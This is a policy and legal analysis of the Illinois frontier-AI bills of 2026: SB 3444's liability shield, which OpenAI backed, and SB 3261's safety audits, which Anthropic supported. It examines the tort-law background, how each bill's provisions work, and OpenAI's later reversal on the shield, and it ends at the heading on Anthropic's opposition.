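# Anthropic's opposition to Illinois bill SB 3444 and its support for the safety audits in SB 3261

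## The two bills, the companies and the law on AI harm before them

In the spring of 2026 the Illinois Senate considered two competing bills on disasters involving advanced AI, and two leading AI companies took opposite sides. Senate Bill 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for such a disaster if they had published certain safety documents and had not caused it intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, testified for the bill. In mid-April Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told WIRED and then Fortune that it opposed SB 3444. It supported Senate Bill 3261, which would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay for an outside audit every year. Munis (2026) reported both positions in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, published by Fortune on April 17. Neither bill became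 law. Illinois instead enacted a third, SB 315, which was signed on July 6 (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Libertyville, filed SB 3261 on February 3, 2026. By the end of the month, six more Democratic senators and one Republican, Sue Rezin, had signed on, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) page. Rep. Daniel Didech, a Democrat from Buffalo Grove, had filed a companion bill, HB 4705, in the House on January 29. That bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 27, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) page, so only the Senate version was still advancing when Anthropic made its statement.

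Sen. Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4. Only legislators may introduce bills in Illinois, so a company that wants one needs a sponsor. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, called SB 3444 an initiative of OpenAI. Cunningham also chaired the Senate's three-member AI and Social Media subcommittee, which received both bills. Rezin, a co-sponsor of SB 3261, was also a member.

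The subcommittee took testimony on April 9, a few days before Anthropic's statement. Edly-Allen presented SB 3261 and Cunningham presented SB 3444. Neither had long to speak, because the Senate's online hearings on April 9 and 10 covered nearly 50 bills, by the count in IPM Newsroom's *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*.

### How a bill moves through the Illinois Senate

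Under the rules of the Illinois Senate (2025), every new bill goes first to the Committee on Assignments. The Senate president picks four of its six members and the minority leader picks the other two. Assignments decides whether to send the bill to a standing committee, which may hand it to a subcommittee that reports back. If a majority of the standing committee's members vote "do pass", the bill goes to the full Senate, where senators can amend it on second reading and vote on it on third reading. Passage takes 30 of the 59 senators, then 60 of the 118 House members, and then the bill goes to the governor.

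The Assignments Committee sent SB 3261 and SB 3444 to the Executive Committee on February 17. Both bills went to Cunningham's subcommittee the next day but advanced no further.

The bills stopped at a deadline. The Senate president sets dates by which committees must report their bills, and a bill still in committee when its date passes returns automatically to Assignments, without a vote. The president can also move the date to keep a viable bill under consideration. SB 3444 had four deadlines, on March 27, April 24, May 15 and May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Anthropic opposed the bill publicly while the second deadline was in effect, and the Senate then extended the deadline twice more.

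SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed, and SB 3261, which it supported, both ended on May 22, when they went back to Assignments under the same rule. Dozens of other bills, on subjects from Medicaid to data centers, went back that day too, according to the list of legislation on the Illinois General Assembly's *Graciela Guzmán (D)* page. It is hard to credit or blame anyone in particular, because so many bills went back together and SB 3444 had no recorded committee vote that might show how senators had divided.

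### How an injured person could already sue

Without either bill, a person harmed through an AI system could still sue, mainly under tort law, the part of the common law that deals with compensation for injuries. Judges have built up the common law case by case.

The usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a developer releases a medical chatbot without checking its advice on doses, and a patient follows the advice and dies. The family would argue that a careful company would have checked. Recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, is a more serious charge. The developer would be reckless if its own tests had shown that the chatbot recommended a fatal dose and it had released the chatbot anyway. Recklessness is harder to prove because the family would need evidence of what people inside the company knew. SB 3444 distinguished between these two kinds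 of fault.

Some claims require no proof of fault. Under strict liability, a demolition firm that uses explosives must pay for a neighbor's cracked wall however carefully it worked. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, "the state of mind, or the fault associated with the harm, does not matter" typically. That description fits explosives, but a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that it also fits building or releasing an advanced AI model.

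Product liability law lets the buyer of a defective good, such as a toaster that catches fire because of bad wiring, sue the manufacturer, often without having to prove carelessness. It is much less clear how this law applies to a chatbot, whose output differs with every prompt and may look more like a service or speech than a product. At the April 9 hearing, Sen. Rachel Ventura presented a measure to define AI as a product, and Rezin presented one to hold companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information leads to physical or financial harm. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected to defining AI as a product. Abbate argued that the technology changes constantly and responds to what people type, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment, Cutinello reported. Ventura's AI Product Liability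 Act, SB 3502, also went back to Assignments on May 22.

Whatever the claim, the injured person must also prove causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct actually led to the harm and was closely enough connected to it. If a man asks a chatbot about poisons and then kills someone, the developer will argue that any library has the same information and that the man chose to commit murder. Causation is probably the hardest part of a case to prove for the disasters that both bills address, such as an attack with a biological weapon, because the harm would usually depend on a criminal's own decision.

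People were already bringing similar suits. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which argued for regulation at the hearing, told senators that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide following conversations with chatbots. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* noted that OpenAI faced several wrongful death suits. Rezin said that several families had settled out of court. A settlement compensates the family but leaves no ruling on whether the developer was negligent, whether the chatbot was a product or whether it caused the death. These cases also concern individual deaths, so they offer limited guidance on the disasters SB 3444 dealt with, which involved at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in property damage.

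### Lawsuits after harm and duties before it

After someone is hurt, the victim or the family can sue the company for compensation, and a judge or jury decides whether the company was careful enough. Companies that expect to be sued may also change what they do beforehand to avoid it. How strongly the threat of lawsuits affects AI developers is one of the main disagreements behind the two bills.

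A regulatory duty applies whether or not anyone is hurt. The legislature sets out what the company must do, and a public official enforces it. One example is the House companion to SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have let the Illinois attorney general sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer failed to publish its safety plan, even if all the developer's models had worked perfectly. An injured person could not have sued under the act, because it contained no private right of action, meaning a statutory right for individuals to sue over a breach. That person would have had only the common law claims above.

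SB 3261 would require large chatbot providers to assess and reduce the risk that a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and to report a child's death or injury to the attorney general within 15 days. A provider that broke those rules could face a penalty, but the bill would give the child's family no new claim for compensation. Some press coverage confused these duties with liability for the harm itself. Munis, for example, wrote that the bill would hold developers liable if a model caused such harm to a child.

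SB 3261 created duties but did not change the rules on compensation. SB 3444 changed those rules to offer developers a liability shield as a reward for publishing. A developer was free to publish nothing, but would not then have received the shield.

### What counts as a frontier model

Both bills applied to frontier models, the most powerful AI models at a given time, and identified them mainly by the amount of computing used in training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. The threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations. A single chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running together continuously would need about 116 days.

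*Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, notes that the number matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which imposed reporting requirements on models above that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using its number.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a stand-in for its danger, and its appeal is mostly practical. HB 4705 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a frontier model every year after considering, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will cover a model, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. A count of operations does fairly well on the first two, since companies plan their computing budgets in advance. A test of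 the model's capabilities would track danger better, but it can't be run until the model exists. The count's weakness is that smaller models may be dangerous too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, the Senate version, states in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

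The two definitions differed. SB 3261 counted the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), did not address later tuning, but it also covered any model whose computing cost more than $100 million, regardless of the number of operations. The bill contained no procedure for updating either figure.

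Most of SB 3261's duties on catastrophic risk applied only to a "large frontier developer", one with at least $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates. Smaller frontier developers still had to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. SB 3444 had no revenue test, so any company that had begun training a frontier model could qualify for its liability shield.

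### What California and New York already required

Before Illinois legislated, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, already required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of these laws and the law Illinois later passed. The two earlier laws concentrate on the worst harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the state attorney general can enforce them, and they contain no private right of action. Advocates wanted both laws to require outside audits, but neither did. California's law also did not change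 liability for harm, so the liability shield in SB 3444 and the yearly audit in SB 3261 went beyond what either state had enacted.

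## What SB 3444 would have changed in the law

The main provision of SB 3444, Section 10(a), provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met certain conditions. Most of the rest of the six-page bill defined those harms, set out what the developer had to publish, and gave it other ways to qualify for this protection. The Illinois General Assembly's record lists no amendments, so the version Cunningham introduced is the only one.

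### Which disasters counted as critical harm

An event had to be large enough, and it had to come about in a particular way. On size, a frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" either $1 billion or more in damage to property rights or the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The harm also had to come about through one of two routes:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
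- conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it, provided the crime requires intent, recklessness or negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

Suppose a model breaks into a power company's computers without anyone directing it, and 100 people die in the resulting blackout. That would probably be a critical harm by the second route. If a criminal gang directed the same break-in step by step, the blackout would fall outside the definition, because there would be meaningful human intervention and no weapon of a listed kind. The victims' families could then sue the developer as before. The shield therefore left out a big category of large disasters, those caused by cyberattacks that people direct.

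Under SB 3444, a bad actor's use of AI to develop such a weapon would have counted as a critical harm only if it led to at least 100 victims or $1 billion in property damage. The liability shield would not have applied to a chemical attack that injured 30 people and did little property damage. Some press coverage omitted this condition, including *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), which listed the use of AI to develop such a weapon as a critical harm in itself.

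### What a developer had to do to earn the shield

Section 10(a) set three conditions:

1. The developer did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harm.
2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website, and adhered to that protocol before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report on its website when it released the model.

The bill omits the "and" between the second and third conditions. But its next sentence refers to both as requirements, and the official synopsis joins them, so a court would almost certainly have required both.

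Several summaries missed the requirement that developers follow the protocol they published. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, described the bill in detail but gave publishing the two documents as the condition for the liability shield, and Tolomia likewise wrote that companies had to make their reports public. The mistake may well come from the synopsis on the bill's first page, which mentions publishing a protocol but not following it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's full text, a developer would have lost the shield if it published a promise to test its model for help with biological weapons and then skipped the test.

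SB 3444 would have let developers choose whether to publish a safety plan, although Munis wrote that the bill required one. Munis also wrote that the bill had no measure for enforcement, and no official would have checked a plan or fined anyone for a bad one. Any check would have come in court after a disaster, when the victims' lawyers could demand the developer's testing records and argue that the developer had broken its own protocol.

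### What the two documents had to contain

Under Section 15, the protocol had to document how the developer manages, assesses and mitigates the risk of critical harm from its frontier models. It had to include a "high-level summary" of:

- the tests the developer uses to assess the risk of reasonably foreseeable critical harms;
- the thresholds at which it considers a model a critical risk, how it decides whether a model has reached one, and examples of what it may do then;
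- its mitigations, and how it assesses whether they work;
- whether and how it will use third parties to assess risks, capabilities or mitigations;
- its cybersecurity practices, including how it secures the weights of unreleased models against tampering and theft;
- how it will monitor for critical harm and respond, if it deploys the model itself; and
- how it decides that a model presents material new risks and needs further assessment.

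Section 20 required a shorter transparency report, in which the developer had to name the model, summarize the results of the assessments carried out under the protocol, and describe what it had done about any risks it found. The developer could redact either document as necessary to protect model security and integrity, trade secrets and proprietary information. The bill did not require it to explain redactions or give any official the unredacted version.

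These are lists of topics with no standard of quality. The bill set no minimum test and no level of risk above which a developer had to withhold a model. A developer could satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it would use none, and the item on thresholds required only "potential actions the developer may take". A court could have rejected a protocol with no thresholds, but would have had little basis in the text for rejecting one with lax thresholds.

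This also weakens the adherence condition, because a vague promise is hard to break. A company's lawyer would have had good reason to prefer a promise to assess biological risk "as appropriate" over a promise to run 500 test prompts in 12 languages.

The bill named no auditor and set no penalty for a poor protocol. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for these extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement". Developers would have had to follow their protocols, which makes the requirement somewhat stronger than the press summaries suggested. But the text mostly supports Weil's judgment, because each developer would have written its own protocol.

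### Other ways to qualify

A developer could also get the shield without meeting the second and third conditions in full.

The broadest exception was for models similar to earlier ones. A developer needed neither document if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or in risks of critical harm between the new model and one it had already evaluated "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". PPC Land noted that this would help companies that release incremental updates. However, the comparison had to be with a model the developer had evaluated. If it evaluated model A and then released B without an evaluation, it would have to compare model C with A, and by then many small improvements might add up to a material difference. No official would have reviewed the developer's judgment at release, so the first outside review would probably have been by a judge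 after a disaster.

Section 10(b) gave two more options to a developer that had "produced" a protocol substantially similar to the bill's. One was to accept as binding the European Union's safety and security requirements under Article 56 of its AI Act. Article 56 is the basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was finalized on July 10, 2025, according to PPC Land.

The developer could instead sign an agreement with a US federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, facilitate evaluations such as assessments of cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly available models. The developer then had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had such an agreement. A materially false or misleading certification was the only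 act the bill expressly called a violation, and the bill set no fine even for that.

The European and federal routes were optional under the bill, although Cutinello described them as requirements. A developer could rely on its own published protocol instead.

In some ways these routes were easier than the main one. A developer had to have produced a protocol, but the bill did not mention publishing or following it. The developer had to agree to be bound by the European requirements, but the shield did not depend on whether it then complied. It had to give a federal agency access to its models, but the models did not have to pass any evaluation.

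Section 10(b) also had a drafting problem. A developer that took either route would "be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which includes the condition about intent and recklessness. A developer that had recklessly caused a catastrophe could have argued that, under the literal text, its agreement with an agency satisfied that condition too. A court would probably have rejected this argument, since it makes little sense for an earlier contract to excuse recklessness. The drafters could have avoided the problem by referring only to the two publishing conditions.

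Section 25(b) might have mattered most in practice. It would have treated a developer as complying with the Illinois act if the developer complied with another state's "substantially similar frontier model safety and security framework". The largest developers already had to publish safety frameworks under California's SB 53. If a court had found that law similar enough, a company that obeyed it would have received a liability shield in Illinois without doing anything new, even though California gave it no such shield.

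Finally, the whole act, including the liability shield, would have stopped applying if the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements for developers of frontier models". If Congress had passed a law on safety reports that did not mention liability, developers in Illinois would have returned to the ordinary law of negligence. The bill did not define how much overlap was enough, or specify what would happen to a lawsuit over a disaster that happened before the federal law.

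### The same attack with 99 victims and with 100

A hypothetical case shows what the shield would have done. A company trains a frontier model and publishes a protocol promising to test, with English prompts, whether the model will help with biological weapons. It runs those tests, fixes what it finds, and publishes its transparency report on the day of release. It never tests in other languages, though that would be cheap and all its competitors do it. A man asks the model for help in another language, gets it, and releases a pathogen in a train station. The attack kills or seriously injures 99 people and does little property damage.

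Under existing law, the families' best claim is negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) identifies ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers currently. The families would argue that a reasonably careful company would have tested other languages. The competitors' practice would help them, because courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

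The company would argue that the attacker caused the deaths. Courts now tend to accept that defense only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. The company would find it hard to deny that the misuse was foreseeable. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Illinois subcommittee that at least three leading developers had disclosed, in their own safety evaluations, that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, Cutinello reported. The company's own protocol, which includes tests for that danger, would also be evidence that the misuse was foreseeable.

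The families could still lose. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that "foreseeability" is flexible, and that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse they could foresee. States might well split over AI in the same way. But the families would have a serious claim that a judge might let go to a jury.

SB 3444 would not have changed the law for these 99 victims. The attack is not a critical harm, because there are fewer than 100 victims and the property damage is far below $1 billion.

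Now suppose one more person in the station is seriously injured. That makes the attack a critical harm by the weapon route. The company was careless but probably not reckless, because it had no idea the model would answer in other languages. It also followed its protocol and published both documents, so it would owe nothing to any of the 100 victims, including the 99 who could have sued if the last person had escaped. If each claim were worth $5 million, the company's maximum exposure would fall from $495 million to zero.

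The result depends on what the company did as well as on the number of victims:

| What the company did | 99 victims | 100 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Was careless, but met every condition | Victims can sue for negligence | Shield applies |
| Was careless, and skipped a test that its protocol promised | Victims can sue for negligence | Victims can sue for negligence |
| Knew from its tests that the model would help, and released it anyway | Victims can sue | Victims can sue |

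PPC Land wrote that SB 3444 required proof of intentional or reckless conduct before a developer could be liable. That is right only for developers that qualified for the bill's protection. A developer that broke its protocol and did not qualify another way would have faced an ordinary negligence suit, even after a catastrophe.

The cutoff would also have given the company a reason to argue that more people were seriously injured, and the victims a reason to argue that fewer were. The bill did not define "serious injury", so a case might have depended on whether one patient's lung damage counted. It also had no rule on timing. If the 100th victim fell ill a year after the attack, the company could have tried to use that illness to end the suits the others had already filed.

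SB 3444 would not have limited suits over smaller harms, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against a chatbot company that Ramakrishnan lists among the first major tort cases about these models. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and the parties later settled. Under the bill, a developer could have been liable for one death caused by its carelessness but not for a thousand.

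### Anat Lior's criticism of the recklessness standard

Drexel law professor Anat Lior objected to this part of the bill, telling Munis that fault typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. Lior said the bill was "setting the bar very low" and that it would be very hard to prove intent where AI is involved.

The comparison assumes that courts would treat frontier AI like explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, because few companies build such models and the risks might be unusually large. But they add that courts are quite hesitant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, and usually do not apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. Lior has argued in academic work for strict liability for AI, while Ramakrishnan, who cites that work, defends negligence as the better foundation.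 Negligence is the safer assumption about what Illinois victims could count on in 2026. The bill would have given them less than either standard, so Lior's conclusion holds even if the comparison with dangerous activities does not.

Lior's point about proof needs more qualification. Victims would not have had to show intent, since recklessness was enough to defeat the shield, and a plaintiff can sometimes prove recklessness from internal emails and test results. The bill also did not assign the burden of proof. Its wording resembles a defense, which a defendant in a civil case usually has to prove. If it were read that way, the developer would have had to show that it was not reckless. Lior's worry would have been much stronger if the burden had fallen on the victims instead.

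A reckless developer is the most likely to have left evidence. If a company never ran a test, a plaintiff would find no alarming result, and the bill would have treated the company's ignorance as carelessness rather than recklessness, unless it had promised the test in its protocol.

### Questions the bill left open

The bill left unclear what a developer had to do after releasing a model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm, but the shield depended on whether it had adhered to the protocol "prior to the release". A company could apparently have promised to watch for misuse, released the model, then disbanded the monitoring team and kept the shield. Victims could best have replied that abandoning the monitoring was itself reckless.

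Unreleased models raised a different problem. Developers use their most powerful models internally, and thieves may steal a model's weights before release, as Ramakrishnan discusses. If a stolen model then enabled a catastrophe, the developer would not yet have had to publish a transparency report. A court might have denied the shield because there was no report, or granted it because none was due.

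The bill also left unclear whether the state could sue, for example to recover what it spent on hospitals and decontamination after a biological attack. Section 10(a) barred liability "for critical harms", with no exception for public plaintiffs, so a developer would have had a good argument that it blocked such a suit. The attorney general might have done better with a claim that the company had deceived customers about safety, since the liability would then be for the deception rather than for the critical harm. PPC Land described the provision as a shield against civil liability, which is the natural reading, though the word "civil" does not appear in Section 10(a).

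The bill also did not address victims in other states. Each state has its own tort law, and a pathogen released in Chicago could reach Indiana within hours. An Indiana court might have applied Indiana negligence law to deaths there, and the company would then have had to defend itself over a careless release that was excused under Illinois law.

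## Why OpenAI backed SB 3444 and later rejected its liability shield

OpenAI's public case for SB 3444 was mostly about who should regulate AI and how many sets of rules a developer should have to follow. Its representatives did not defend the liability shield in the statements reporters quoted in April 2026, and in May the company told the Illinois Senate that it did not support that part of the bill.

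### What OpenAI said for the bill in April

OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice told WIRED that the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting the people and businesses of Illinois have the technology, Tolomia reported. SB 3444's scope fit that description. The bill covered only frontier models and only enormous disasters, so it would not have affected a hospital that bought scheduling software or a small company that sold it.

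Caitlin Niedermeyer, whom PPC Land identifies as a member of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, testified for the bill. Niedermeyer warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. Developers usually release the same model nationwide. If one state requires incident reports within 24 hours and another within 72, and they define incidents differently, a developer needs two procedures for the same model, which may not make either state safer. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, told senators at the April 9 hearing that smaller companies would struggle to keep up with differing state rules. Catlin added that some companies might stop operating in Illinois if it became a "compliance outlier", according to Cutinello.

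SB 3444 fit the patchwork argument fairly well. It imposed no requirements on developers, accepted European requirements or a federal agreement in place of its own conditions, and would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it. A company that already followed one of those regimes might have had no extra work in Illinois. But the argument supports only recognizing other regimes, not the liability shield. The shield would itself have made Illinois an outlier, since neither California nor New York had given developers anything like it.

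OpenAI had proposed the same European and federal routes eight months earlier. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Gov. Gavin Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code. It had also committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models, so it was well placed to use either route.

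The letter contains OpenAI's best argument for a federal system. Some tests of a model require sensitive information and national security expertise, and Lehane wrote that a state "simply cannot do" them. That is hard to dispute for tests related to biological weapons. Testing whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous requires specialists, and perhaps classified material, that a state attorney general's office is unlikely to have. The argument is weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which a state can enforce without running any tests.

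Lehane also asked California to spare smaller developers from costly rules and from liability that might drive them out of the state. This concern did little to justify SB 3444, because the bill's shield was available only to developers of frontier models, and few startups can afford to train one.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Munis that the company hoped state laws would "inform a national framework" and that it would keep working with states until Congress acted. The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's work with legislators in California and New York on laws with safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance.

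Sen. Bill Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, gave much less explanation. He described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* At the April hearing he spoke as chair about finding the best path forward on all the bills, and Cutinello's account includes no argument from him for the shield. In May he told Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers wanted to help create a "de facto national standard", but he was talking about a later package of eight bills, so the remark is poor evidence of what SB 3444 was for.

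### The argument for a conditional shield

There is a reasonable argument for the shield, although most of it has to be reconstructed. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts policies on harm from AI agents into three kinds: ordinary liability (the stick), immunity in exchange for precautions (the carrot), and compensation without proof of fault (the net). SB 3444 offered a carrot. Illinois had no law requiring developers to write or follow a safety protocol, and the legislature could either order them to do so or offer them something valuable if they did.

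Suppose a company thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance each year of carelessly causing a disaster that would cost it $10 billion in damages. Its expected liability is $10 million a year. A good safety protocol would cut the chance in half, and with it the expected liability. The company compares its total yearly cost, meaning the protocol plus whatever expected liability remains:

| Cost of the protocol | No protocol | Protocol without a shield | Protocol with a shield |
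|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $10 million | $8 million | $3 million |
| $7 million | $10 million | $12 million | $7 million |

The shield changes the company's decision only in the lower row. Without the shield, the $7 million protocol costs more than it saves, so the company does nothing. With it, the protocol is worth buying, and the risk to the public falls by half. In the upper row, the company would have adopted the protocol anyway, so the legislature gains nothing by giving up the victims' right to sue.

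A conditional shield therefore works best when it requires substantial work that companies would not otherwise do. SB 3444 required little, since developers would have written their own protocols and the largest already had to publish a safety framework in California. For those companies, the claim that the shield would reward work not yet required by law was true only of Illinois law. Haykel's examples of what a company might give in exchange for immunity include third-party audits as well as disclosure. A legislature could also license outside bodies to check developers every year and protect only those that passed, but SB 3444 included no such check.

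Another argument for a shield is that it could make developers more willing to look for dangers and disclose them. A company that tests for a danger and records what it finds creates evidence that a plaintiff can use. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort suits to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If a developer found a problem, fixed it imperfectly and published the results, SB 3444 would have protected it from a claim that it should have done better. But Ramakrishnan does not think legislatures can adequately remove this deterrent by changing the liability rules. SB 3444 would also have left a developer open to liability if it found a grave danger and recklessly ignored it, so a company worried about lawsuits would still have had some reason not to look.

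A shield also gives a company more certainty. Under negligence law, a jury decides, perhaps years after a disaster, what a careful developer should have done. A company with a shield knows more in advance about what it must do to avoid liability, so it may be more willing to release a useful model. This would connect the shield to Radice's point about getting the technology to people and businesses, though Radice did not say so in the statement to WIRED.

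OpenAI itself argued for reducing serious risks, keeping AI available, avoiding a patchwork of state rules and moving toward federal ones. It had also made part of the argument about incentives. In his letter, Lehane urged states to "encourage and incentivize" developers to work with federal agencies, but he proposed rewarding them by recognizing them as compliant with state rules and did not mention immunity from lawsuits. At the Illinois hearings, TechNet came closest to making the full argument. Catlin asked for "clear incentives for responsible behavior" without a single compliance regime for everyone, Capitol News Illinois reported. The trade of immunity for a protocol and the points about candor and certainty are reconstructions of what a defender of SB 3444 could have said.

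### OpenAI rejects the safe harbor in May

In the week of May 11, Senate Democrats introduced the package of eight AI bills, with SB 315 at its center. Like SB 3261, SB 315 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and pay for a yearly outside audit. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that the bill followed private negotiations that included OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in Springfield. On May 13, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore's outlet that the company supported SB 315. Anthropic's lobbyist, James Hartmann, told the Senate Executive Committee that his client supported it too.

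Niedermeyer submitted written testimony to the Senate that same week, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer was first to report. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it also contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and opened a path toward harmonization with emerging national standards. OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbor, Niedermeyer added, and some people had taken this as support for having no liability at all. A spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that OpenAI would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted.

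After the change of bill, O'Leary still wanted national standards, and said that laws in California, New York and Illinois were creating a "de facto nationwide approach" in the meantime. Lehane called this strategy "reverse federalism" in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published the week after the endorsement. The plan was to persuade several big states to copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard. Lehane modeled it on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws.

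OpenAI left out the liability shield when it later set out what these laws should contain. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed safety frameworks with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He also wrote that CAISI could help prevent harm, so that safety would not depend mainly on "accountability afterward". A person can prefer prevention without wanting to take away anyone's right to sue.

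Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had backed SB 315 since its earlier form as SB 3261, told Transformer that two frontier companies endorsing outside audits was a very positive change. According to Transformer, this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed such audits in a state bill.

Nathan Calvin's reaction carries more weight because Calvin had often fought OpenAI. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group, whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 over work on California's SB 53. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken that law and had succeeded in weakening New York's. Calvin had expected OpenAI to seek a version of the Illinois bill without audits, and was pleasantly surprised. Calvin said the company's earlier state lobbying had looked "reactive and haphazard", while Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset, perhaps after the company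 realized that some of its approach was not working.

Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have come to better appreciate the stakes or, less generously, that Lehane might simply have been "reading the room". The reaction to SB 3444 had been harsh. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by abandoning the shield. Politico noted that the state laws OpenAI favored created little new liability for catastrophic harms.

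The audits would cost OpenAI money, but an established company can afford them more easily than a new rival. In August, when OpenAI proposed changes to California's SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported a similar criticism, that the added expense could become a regulatory "moat" that protects companies like OpenAI from competition. Stricter rules may have that effect even if it wasn't OpenAI's reason for supporting them.

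### Whether OpenAI had supported the shield itself

OpenAI supported SB 3444 as a whole in April, and in its reported statements from that month it neither praised nor objected to the liability shield specifically. Niedermeyer's account in May is accurate to that extent.

This is not a very convincing account of what OpenAI had been supporting, because the shield was the center of the bill. The protocol and the transparency report were only conditions for getting it. The "pathway toward harmonization" that Niedermeyer gave as a reason for the testimony was also only a way to qualify for the shield, since a company that accepted the European requirements or signed a federal agreement would have received only protection from liability under SB 3444. Without the shield, the rest of the bill would not have required developers to do anything.

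If OpenAI disliked the bill's main provision, it also could easily have said so to either of two reporters. WIRED's April story was about a bill to limit lawsuits over catastrophes, and Radice responded with a statement supporting "approaches like this". A week later, when Munis asked about the same bill, a spokesperson talked about transparency and national standards.

The bill's origin also counts against the explanation, though less decisively. A company that initiates a bill usually has some influence over its contents, and two of the ways to qualify for the shield closely match what Lehane had asked of California. But Cunningham's description does not establish whether OpenAI asked for the shield or someone else added it to a draft about harmonization.

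Another possibility is that the shield was an opening bid. One reader commented on *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a repost of Transformer's report on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax, that people often file a bill in its most favorable form to leave room for negotiation. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the idea fits the sequence of events, since OpenAI began with a bill that reduced its liability and settled for one that left liability alone and added audits. It fits less well with Niedermeyer's testimony, because using a provision to bargain goes beyond staying silent about it.

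## Why Anthropic opposed SB 3444

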